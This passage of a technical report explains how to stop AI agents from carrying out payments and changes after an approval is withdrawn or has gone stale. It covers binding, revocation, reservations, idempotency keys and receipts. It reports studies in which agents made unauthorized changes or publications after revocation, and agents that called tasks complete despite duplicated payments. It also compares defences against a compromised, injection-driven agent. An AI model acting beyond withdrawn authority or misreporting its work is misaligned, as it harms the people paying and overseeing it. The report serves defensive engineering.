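   ∧ Live(g, c, σ) ∧ Current(P, σ) ∧ Ready(O, σ)
   ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e, σ)
```

In the formula, c is the exact effect, σ is the state of all the relevant records at the commit point, C is the set of justifications offered, and ∧ means "and." Each justification J consists of a grant g, premises P, dependencies O, a binding b and an eligibility claim e. The payment is authorized if at least one justification has every part required by the company's policy, each part comes from a source trusted under the policy for that part, all the parts refer to that justification, and the five conditions hold. A policy may omit premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't apply, but it must always require the grant and the binding.

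An action needs only one complete justification, so withdrawing an approval doesn't always stop it. If a manager withdraws her approval of a payment but her deputy has separately approved it, the payment still goes out. That is fine if she withdrew only because she was going on leave, but not if she had discovered that the goods were faulty. A company that wants any manager to be able to stop a payment has to write that into the policy, for example by requiring that no manager has objected.

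Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories to find out how such failures occur in real products. They describe flaws, since fixed, in three agent products (OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code). In twelve, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with different arguments, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after something it depended on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened.

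These advisories support some parts of the rule better than others. By Santos-Grueiro's classification, 13 of the 17 flaws concern the binding, three concern premises, one concerns the grant, and none concerns dependencies or eligibility. Thirteen of the advisories are about one product, OpenClaw, so they don't show how common each flaw is in other products. Still, they suggest that a company should first tie each approval to the exact action, then add the checks for later changes.

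### Mixing evidence from two approvals

Requiring all parts to belong to one justification prevents an error that is easy to make in code. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 for a change when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the change at that version but later revokes it.

| | Is the approval in force? | Version it was given for | Is that the current version? |
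|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |

A program that checks each condition separately first looks for an approval in force and finds approval 3. It then looks for evidence that matches the current version, version 8, and finds approval 4's. Both searches succeed, so the program accepts the change, although no approval in force was given for version 8. The program should instead check that a single approval meets every condition.

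Suppose that version 8 of the purchase order for invoice 2093 records that Nordholm delivered only half the goods. The manager approved the payment at version 7, before anyone knew this. Her deputy approved it at version 8 without reading the note about the delivery, then noticed the note and withdrew the approval. The amount, payee and account are the same in both approvals, so comparing the digests would not reveal the problem. A program that combined the two approvals would pay the full EUR 1,840.

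CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's system for applying the rule, rejects such mixtures because each signed statement identifies the justification it belongs to. In a constructed test with LangChain, it rejected a change with a mixed justification, but allowed the same change once Santos-Grueiro removed this check. Mixed evidence appears only in constructed cases and in none of the 17 advisories, so it may be rare in practice. But a mixture requires no forgery, since every statement in it is genuine and current, and the protection added only 88 lines of code.

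### Checking and acting in one step

Checking again just before the payment shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the manager can still withdraw her approval between the check and the payment. The system has to do both as one indivisible operation, commonly by using a database lock. It locks the approval record, checks it, makes the payment and releases the lock. Any withdrawal then takes effect either before the check, so the system refuses to pay, or after the payment, so the system can tell the manager she was too late.

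Santos-Grueiro compared four arrangements on three small systems, each with four authorized and four unauthorized changes.

| Arrangement | Unauthorized changes applied | Authorized changes applied |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| A final check of the resource, followed by the change | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Full check and change in one step | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CommitGate first, then the same single step | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

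The setups in the last two rows are equally safe, so the protection came from the indivisible step. A service needs something like CommitGate if it can't make the full check itself; otherwise, CommitGate only adds an earlier refusal and a clearer reason for it.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. A program changed permissions, policies or targets after the first check, which made 4,403 of 10,302 actions invalid. A system that relied on the first check let all 4,403 through. Checking the whole context at the commit point stopped all of them and allowed the 5,899 valid actions. Checking only the action still let 60.5% of the invalid ones through.

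For invoice 2093, the company's lock doesn't cover the bank's computers. The external system can hold the lock until it has sent the payment instruction, but if the manager withdraws approval after that, the company can only ask for the money back.

### Reservations between separate services

One lock is also impossible if the approvals and the resource belong to different services. The paying service can lock its own records, but it can't stop the manager from withdrawing her approval in the approval service at the same moment. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permission that the paying service can use once:

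1. The approval service checks that the manager's approval is in force and issues a signed reservation. It names the approval, the exact payment, the versions of the policy and the supplier record, an expiry time and a one-time number.
2. In one indivisible step, the paying service checks the reservation against its own records and clock, marks the number as used and makes the payment.

Santos-Grueiro tested this in 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services. A version check on the ticket missed every withdrawn approval. Reading both services before the change caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn, but not those withdrawn after the reading. The reservation method blocked the change in both cases, and every method allowed the legitimate changes.

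In all of these runs, the withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation. If the withdrawal comes afterwards, the reservation stays usable until it expires. In a separate scripted case, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. After a withdrawal at tick 11, the change could still go through at tick 12 but not at tick 13. In general, a reservation can be used for at most τ + 2ε after it was issued, where τ is its intended lifetime and ε is the largest error of either clock. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a payment could still go out up to 1.002 seconds after the manager withdrew her approval. A company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately has to make reservations revocable or have the two services coordinate every payment.

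A shorter reservation lifetime reduces this risk, but more reservations expire before they are used. When 16 requests for different targets arrived together, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. When all 16 were for the same target, only one succeeded, whatever the lifetime, because the first change gave the target a new version number and the other reservations still had the old one.

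The accounts agent would have this problem with a batch of Nordholm invoices if every payment changed the supplier record. The reservation should therefore depend only on the facts that matter, such as the account number and whether the company has blocked the supplier. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, checks limited to the relevant facts allowed all nine harmless changes to unrelated data, while checks against a counter for the whole service refused all nine.

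CommitGate itself adds little delay. Its check typically took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program's, and it lengthened the complete path, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds, by less than one millisecond on average. Both programs used reservations, so the comparison doesn't show how much delay reservations add. Even 57 milliseconds would be negligible compared with the time a manager takes to decide.

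### Withdrawals that do not reach the point of action

A payment can still go out after the manager's screen shows the approval as withdrawn if several gateways keep their own copies of the permission. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) show how this can happen in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. In their experiment, a server sent a withdrawal to two receivers, each responsible for passing it to four gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored it, but the researchers had cut one receiver's connection to its gateways. Those four gateways still had the old permission and carried out all 112 of their calls, out of 225 in total.

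The experiment gave the same result in all 30 repetitions on each of two set-ups. The broken connection affected half the gateways by design, which determined the share of calls, so that share is not an estimate of how often this happens. Liu and colleagues also let a real agent continue working after a withdrawal. When the gateways had received the withdrawal, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the connection was broken, the gateways allowed 344 calls, 145 of which changed files or data.

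Stopping the agent isn't enough either. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that another service can continue work it has already accepted even after the task is canceled, the agent's process is ended and its access token is revoked. If the accounts agent has handed over the payment request, switching off the agent leaves the request in the external system's queue.

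*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests recording which version of a grant authorized each operation, so that the system can check whether that grant has been revoked. For the accounts agent, the simplest design is for the external system to look up the approval at the commit point and keep no copies of it. The manager's screen should show "withdrawn" only once the system has confirmed that it will no longer pay.

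### Would the agent notice the change itself?

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents stop when they learn that an approval has ended, using five models and 18 invented office tasks. Each model had instructions to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The model got no signal, got a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. There was no check at the commit point.

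| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The table shows the number of runs in which the model completed the task with an unauthorized change. Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked many of the requests.

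The first column partly reflects the design, because in many runs no tool could have revealed the change. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the model could have discovered it with an ordinary reading tool. Four of the models still made an unauthorized change in 8 to 13 of those 14 runs, and Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs.

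Notices worked well for the three strongest models, so they are worth sending. They can't replace the final check, because the owner may withdraw approval after the model has made its last decision. This happened in a test with LangChain's approval step. The framework paused for approval and then ran the waiting action directly, so the model could not reconsider. All 28 changes went through without authority, compared with none in matching runs with CommitGate.

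Task-completion scores don't show whether an agent acted after its permission ended. Santos-Grueiro adapted three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public test set, so that the customer's permission ended just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change every time, and they received full marks under τ-bench's official scoring.

In a second study, the same five models fixed two old bugs in a software library, tested the fixes and published them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made twelve attempts to publish to production after the owner had silently revoked the approval. The release service checked only whether the code had changed, and it accepted all twelve. All the code passed its tests. With CommitGate and an indivisible check of the approval, no revoked publication went through, and all twelve publications with a valid approval succeeded.

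The twelve unauthorized publications were expected, since nothing checked the approval. In eleven of twelve protected runs, the agent continued after a refusal and published to a staging area, as its instructions suggested and as it had separate permission to do. This result is more informative than the unauthorized publications. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of steps or made errors, so the study provides little evidence about them.

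### What the guarantee depends on

Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never applies an unauthorized change. The proofs cover a model of the method, not the Python services used in the tests. A company would have to ensure three things itself.

The services that state the facts, called issuers, must be honest and accurate. Each justification needs its own identifier, and its premise must name the version that was current when the approver decided. If an approval service attached approval 3 to version 8 by mistake, CommitGate would accept it. The prototypes for separate services don't fully meet this condition. One uses the version that the agent observed, which the tests had set to the right value in advance.

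The policy must also list every fact that matters. Shu tested a method on 2,560 attacks from another research project. It stopped all the invalid changes of the kinds it was built to track, but 25% of all the attacks succeeded because some involved facts that the method doesn't track. Shu reports that an imitation of Santos-Grueiro's system had a failure rate of 44.5% on the same attacks. Santos-Grueiro replies that the imitation used a different policy and a different final step. A company can't use either figure to predict what would happen under its own policy, which could omit facts that no test set includes.

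Finally, there must be no bypass, or the forgotten script could still pay Nordholm after the manager has withdrawn her approval.

### When the approval service does not answer

A system that looks up every approval at the commit point can't check them when the approval service is down. It can either refuse to act until the service returns (failing closed) or act without the check (failing open). Santos-Grueiro's method fails closed, but it was not tested during outages. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues that blocked a fifth of the update paths, a gateway that refused whenever its lookup failed had an availability loss of 20%. Liu and colleagues let each application choose whether to fail open or closed.

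Failing closed can cause serious disruption. On 12 June 2025, a policy record with blank fields crashed the system that checks requests to Google Cloud, and requests failed around the world. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), recovery began within 40 minutes but took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region. Google promised to redesign the system so that it fails open. That seems sensible for the feature that crashed, a new check on usage quotas, because a customer who briefly exceeds a quota does little harm.

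Payments are different because a wrong payment can lose far more than a delay. Suppose that holding invoice 2093 until the service returns costs the company EUR 2, and that a wrong payment loses the full EUR 1,840. Paying without the check is then cheaper only if fewer than 1 in 920 approvals have become invalid. Even if the usual rate is lower, an attacker who knows that the system pays without the check during an outage has a reason to cause one.

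According to Visa's *Smarter STIP*, when a cardholder's bank can't respond, Visa approves or declines the transaction for the bank under rules set in advance. The company could adopt a similar compromise by storing a limited standing approval in the external system, so that payments of up to EUR 100 to known accounts continue during an outage and everything else waits. The system wouldn't learn during the outage if that approval were withdrawn, so it should cover only amounts the company can afford to lose.

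A few actions are more dangerous to delay than to carry out without approval. For example, if an agent asks to disconnect a server that is leaking customer data, an hour's delay may do more harm than an unauthorized disconnection. The company should identify such actions in advance and not let the agent declare an emergency.

The external system must also distinguish a missing answer from a negative one. CommitGate reports missing evidence separately from outdated evidence, so the system can hold a payment in the first case and reject it in the second. When the approval service is back online, the system must check every held payment again before releasing it, and ask the manager again if her approval has expired.

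## Retries, lost replies and checking the result

Suppose every check passes and the external system sends the payment for invoice 2093. The bank pays Nordholm, but the connection breaks before the bank's reply arrives. The external system gets the same timeout as it would if the payment had never reached the bank. If it treats the timeout as a failure and resends the payment, the company pays twice.

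| Step | What happens | Total paid to Nordholm | What the external system knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It sends the payment | EUR 0 | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The bank pays, but the reply never arrives | EUR 1,840 | The request timed out |
| 3 | It sends the payment again | EUR 1,840 | Nothing yet |
| 4 | The bank treats this as a new payment and pays | EUR 3,680 | One payment succeeded |

Marking the manager's approval as used stops the agent from presenting it again, but doesn't help here because the external system itself repeats the payment.

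According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, performing an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives, is fairly simple. Performing it exactly once is harder. For invoice 2093, sending one payment request may leave Nordholm unpaid, and repeating the request may pay Nordholm twice.

### Why checking before a retry can fail

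When a payment returns an error, checking the account before resending it can prevent a duplicate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test task in which an agent had to pay eight coworkers $200 each. The first payment went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and moved on to the other seven people. In another, it started over and paid the first coworker twice. The task's automatic evaluator missed the duplicate because it checked only who had received money and that each payment was $200.

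Checking for a payment before retrying works if the payment is already visible, but a delayed request can take effect after the check. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services in 25,930 runs. The strongest models, when instructed to do everything exactly once, caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs where only the reply was missing and in 56% of runs where the original request was still on its way. In the delayed cases, they checked, found no result and sent the request again.

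Li also proves that checking cannot solve this without a limit on the delay. Suppose that in one case the bank never received the payment, and in another the payment is stuck in a queue. To get the supplier paid in the first case, the external system must resend the payment within some time T. The bank's records may be out of date by up to λ. If the queue holds the original payment for longer than T + λ, both cases look identical until the system resends, so it also resends in the second case and pays twice. If the bank guarantees a maximum delay, the system can wait that long, plus λ, and then check the bank's records. Li notes that few services document such a maximum.

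### One key for every attempt

An idempotency key lets the external system safely retry a payment without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. The system attaches the same key to every attempt at one payment, and the bank performs at most one payment per key. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that if only the reply is lost, the payment company's server recognizes the key on the second attempt and returns the stored result of the first, so the customer pays once.

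The protection depends on keeping the key. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what each choice leads to after a timeout. Applied to invoice 2093, the number of payments would be:

| Choice after the timeout | The payment failed for good | It is still on its way | It went through unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
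| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a retry uses a new key, the bank treats it as a different payment and has no reason to refuse it. Such a retry is justified only if the system has proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later.

Models sometimes choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed three OpenAI models a valid key and an invalid one. Two always used the valid key. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, used it in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string," but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key." The study covers four invented software tasks and a few wordings, so the rates are weak evidence about other settings. In Li's tests, offering keys on every operation reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%, and all the remaining duplicates came from agents that had omitted the key at first or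 changed it later. The external system should therefore create and store the key itself.

The system also has to choose a key that distinguishes retries from new payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a time window. Two separate payments with the same contents could then look like one if they fell in the same window, and a retry in the next window could look like a new payment if the system recomputed the key. Using the approval's ID as the key avoids both problems, because the approval covers one payment and its ID never changes. Under a standing grant, each payment would need its own ID.

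Providers keep keys for a limited time. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the first version of its interface may delete a key after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key counts as new. Lead Bank recognizes keys for 48 hours. If the external system crashed on Friday evening and retried a payment on Monday with the original key, either provider might pay again. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), the longest possible delay between two attempts must therefore be shorter than the time the provider keeps the key. A draft internet standard for these keys lets each provider set that time. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises customers to retry with the same key and details for 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened.

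Some interfaces don't require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined ACP, a checkout protocol for agents. ACP's ordinary web interface requires a key for every operation that changes a checkout, but its MCP version accepts a request to complete a purchase without one.

Stripe also compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ. This stops an attacker from reusing the key with a new account number, but not from changing the account number before the first attempt. The system therefore still has to compare the first attempt with the approved action description.

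### AID-Guard: one reservation until the outcome is known

The external system sometimes needs to replace a payment instead of repeating it, for example because the first attempt is stuck. The replacement needs a new key, and the bank can't tell that both keys belong to one approval. If the first attempt then goes through late, Nordholm receives both payments, EUR 3,680 in total.

AID-Guard, the protocol by Tong and colleagues, deals with this by reserving the approval's single use before sending anything. The reservation stays in place for as long as the outcome is unknown, so no other payment can use the approval. For invoice 2093, recovery after a missing reply would work like this:

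1. The external system asks the bank what happened to the first attempt. It may also repeat the identical request with the same key.
2. If the bank reports that it paid, the system records the payment and closes the reservation.
3. If the payment hasn't gone through, the system has the bank cancel the attempt for good. The bank must then reject any copy that arrives late, a block that Tong and colleagues call a delivery fence.
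4. Once the bank has confirmed that the attempt had no effect and can't have one later, the system either releases the reservation or transfers it to exactly one replacement for the same payment.

Canceling the attempt only in the company's own software isn't enough, because the request may already be on its way. The provider therefore has to meet four requirements:

- It gives each request a lasting identity, tied to the request's contents.
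- Its cancellation either comes too late because the payment has gone through, or permanently prevents the payment.
- Its status query distinguishes a completed payment from a canceled one.
- It keeps the final status for as long as recovery might take.

#### Trials with payment and email providers

Tong and colleagues tried the protocol with Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. In 210 trials, they sent valid payments, repeats, conflicting uses of a key and requests without authorization. Stripe recorded exactly one payment object in every trial that should have produced one, and none for the unauthorized requests.

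They also tested recovery. In 30 trials, Stripe canceled the first payment, rejected a late attempt to confirm it, and then accepted one replacement. In another 30, they sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment, and each time the cancellation took effect instead of the confirmation. Ten trials included a crash just after the cancellation. Ten more used the email service Resend, and each canceled message led to one delivered replacement. None of these trials produced a duplicate.

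The simultaneous trials can't show what happens when the confirmation comes first, although other trials covered payments that had already gone through. It is also unclear how much AID-Guard's own block helped prevent duplicates. When Tong and colleagues removed it in a separate test, the provider's protections still prevented them.

#### A fully compromised agent

In the test described earlier, which used a fully compromised agent, AID-Guard blocked all 44 harmful sequences of actions and admitted all 44 matching legitimate proposals. Without protection, all 44 attacks did harm, because the test involved no model that could have refused them.

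When Qwen3 Max had instructions to carry out the same attacks, 42 of the 44 succeeded without protection. CaMeL, which separates an agent's plan from untrusted data, let 38 through. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model, let 29 through, and Progent, which applies rules to tool calls, let 14 through. AID-Guard let none through. The comparison favors AID-Guard, because Spotlighting depends on a model that tries to obey its user, and the model in this test had instructions to attack.

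AID-Guard's result is also less surprising than it looks, because it used a strict list built from the test set's correct answers. Such a list blocks anything not on it, though fewer tasks were completed, as described earlier. These attacks ran in simulated offices with no missing replies, so they are evidence about approvals but not about duplicate actions.

AID-Guard is a research prototype. It ran on one trusted Windows computer with invented credentials, and its guarantees fail if an attacker takes over the gateway or its database. An action typically took 6.8 seconds with protection, compared with 2.9 seconds without it, and recovery from a missing reply took about 10 seconds on average. These times are slow for software but acceptable for a payment that has to wait for a manager anyway. The security arguments are sketched in prose and supported by exhaustive searches of small models.

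### A correct call with the wrong result

Even a single correct call by the external system can set off other changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid in a company's database. A trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a record changes, then adds a notification that nobody approved. The call returns success, and anyone who rereads the invoice sees the right status but not the notification.

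Examining the call more closely would not help either, because Wang (2026) found in *Approval Laundering* that checking a call's recorded fields does not reveal effects that arise downstream.

EffectMatch, the system by Zhang and colleagues, compares a command's lasting changes with a list of changes that the company's application approved before execution. It runs the command inside a database transaction and collects all the changes, including those from triggers. It holds the transaction open during the comparison, so it can still undo everything.

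| Result | Condition | What EffectMatch does with the open transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | E is complete and equals A | Makes the changes permanent |
| Diverged | E is complete but differs from A | Undoes them |
| Indeterminate | E may be incomplete | Undoes them |

EffectMatch can establish that E is complete only if it observes or blocks every route by which the command could change something. This is complete mediation applied to the effects of a call. EffectMatch also saves its verdict, and later steps that depend on the change can start only after an exact result.

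Zhang and colleagues tested twelve public tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, and determined the approved results before running the tasks. They then introduced faults, such as a missing change, a repeated change or a wrong value. The final result was wrong in 39 combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions and accepted every run without a fault. A simpler method, which discards the changes whenever a tool reports an error, accepted every wrong result because the faults responsible caused no error. It also rejected twelve runs in which a repeated change had done no harm.

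A larger test used 206 tasks, with 618 runs for each kind of fault. Without a check, 492 of the 1,236 runs with a missing or repeated change saved a wrong result. EffectMatch saved no wrong results and kept all 618 correct results from runs without a fault. However, the approved result was a saved copy from an earlier correct run, so the test shows that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer, but not whether a company can write down that answer in advance.

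The hardest part in practice is probably listing every record that a payment should change. For invoice 2093, these would include the invoice, the supplier's balance and the purchase order. If the company forgot the purchase order, EffectMatch would reject a correct payment record, and if it listed a wrong change, EffectMatch would accept that change.

EffectMatch can also stall because of the same kind of uncertainty that a missing reply causes. In 90 runs, Zhang and colleagues stopped the program after it had saved a correct result but before it had recorded its verdict. All 90 results then had to wait for someone to reconcile them. For a payment, this delay seems better than continuing on a guess. EffectMatch adds little computing time, about 15 milliseconds for the check that every route in a database is covered.

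### What a receipt contains and who can verify it

If Nordholm or an auditor later questions the payment, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on its own word. A receipt is a signed record that others can check. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes receipts for the decisions of a local gate that allows or blocks the actions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each receipt contains:

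- the decision, its time, and the agent and tool involved
- a digest of the complete action
- a digest of the rules in force when the gate decided
- a reference to the matching entry in the gate's log, and a digest of the exported log up to that entry
- the identity of the key that signed the receipt

The gate saves the log entry before it permits the action, so a crash can't leave a permitted action without a record. For invoice 2093, the company should also log the manager's signed approval and the bank's payment reference.

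Anyone can verify such a receipt with the exported log, the full action and the gate's public key. The verifier has to get that key from a source it already trusts, because a forger could sign a fake receipt with his own key and enclose the matching public key.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a receipt matches the log. Zhou tested his own software with correctly signed receipts that contradicted the log, for example by giving a different decision. The verifier accepted five of them because it never compared the decision, tool, reason, rule or time with the log entry. After Zhou added those comparisons, all 13 test cases gave the expected result. Making the false receipts required the signing key, so a dishonest company could do it but an outsider could not.

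Information can also be lost before the gate computes the digest. The part of CATP that reads Codex's requests joins the pieces of a command with spaces, so two different commands can produce the same digest. Checking the receipt later cannot show which of them the agent requested.

A receipt also doesn't show that the log is complete. CATP links its log entries by digests, as Microsoft's toolkit does, but someone can still delete the newest entries and leave a log that looks consistent. An outside party that keeps a checkpoint can detect some of these deletions. In Zhou's test with 600 entries and a checkpoint at entry 400, the checkpoint holder could detect a cut to 350 entries but not a cut to 550.

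#### A decision, an execution and a right effect

CATP's receipt proves that the gate made a decision about an action. It doesn't prove that the action took place, because it certifies a log entry that the gate wrote before permitting the action. Zhou contrasts this with Sello, a design in which the service that receives a request signs the receipt and can therefore state what it observed. For invoice 2093, different records would support different conclusions:

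| Evidence | Who produces it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approval | The manager's device | Her device approved this exact payment |
| Decision receipt | The external system | The payment passed the rules in force at the time |
| Signed payment confirmation | The bank | The bank paid this amount into this account |
| Comparison of approved and actual changes | The external system, from database records | The company's records changed as approved |

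Even all four together don't prove that the company owed the money, because every record in the table would still be genuine if the manager had approved a false invoice.

### Providers that cannot support these guarantees

Many services lack a feature that these methods need. In Li's simulated services, which follow common industry practice, the calls for sending an email, opening a ticket and starting a deployment don't accept an idempotency key, and one social network has no way to list earlier posts. The external system's response should depend on which feature is missing.

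| What the provider lacks | What the external system should do |
|---|---|
| Idempotency keys, although it can look up earlier actions | Look before any retry, after waiting out the maximum delay if the provider guarantees one; otherwise ask a person |
| Both keys and a reliable way to look up the outcome | Send once, then hold the action as "outcome unknown" |
| A cancellation that also blocks late requests | Retry only with the original key, and never issue a replacement |
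| A way to hold changes open before they become permanent | Compare the result afterwards and stop dependent steps if it is wrong or unclear |

*Verified Tool Calls* acknowledges that checking whether an action has already happened before retrying it still leaves a short period in which two requests can overlap. That may be acceptable for a support ticket, where a duplicate is only a nuisance. Repeating an action that only sets a value, such as marking an invoice as paid, usually does no harm unless it triggers something else each time.

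Tong and colleagues set a strict rule for payments. If a provider doesn't support keys and a final status query, AID-Guard may still send the request once. If no reply arrives, it keeps the reservation in place and sends no retry or replacement until an authenticated operator or a provider-specific procedure establishes what happened. For invoice 2093, a colleague would call the bank. The bank would have to confirm that it had rejected or canceled the request, because a payment missing from the bank statement might still be in a queue.

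Meanwhile, the external system should tell the agent that the outcome is unknown, not that the payment failed. Otherwise the agent might submit invoice 2093 again as a new request, and the manager might approve it, believing that Nordholm is still waiting. The reservation covers only the first approval, so the system should also refuse any new payment for an invoice whose earlier payment is unresolved. It can't rely on the agent to notice a duplicate, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

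Some wrong results can't be prevented. Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch can undo changes in a database that it holds open, but it can't recall money from a bank or a message from a recipient's mailbox. In those cases, it records the mismatch and blocks the steps that depend on the wrong result. A correction, such as asking Nordholm for a refund, is a new action and needs its own approval.
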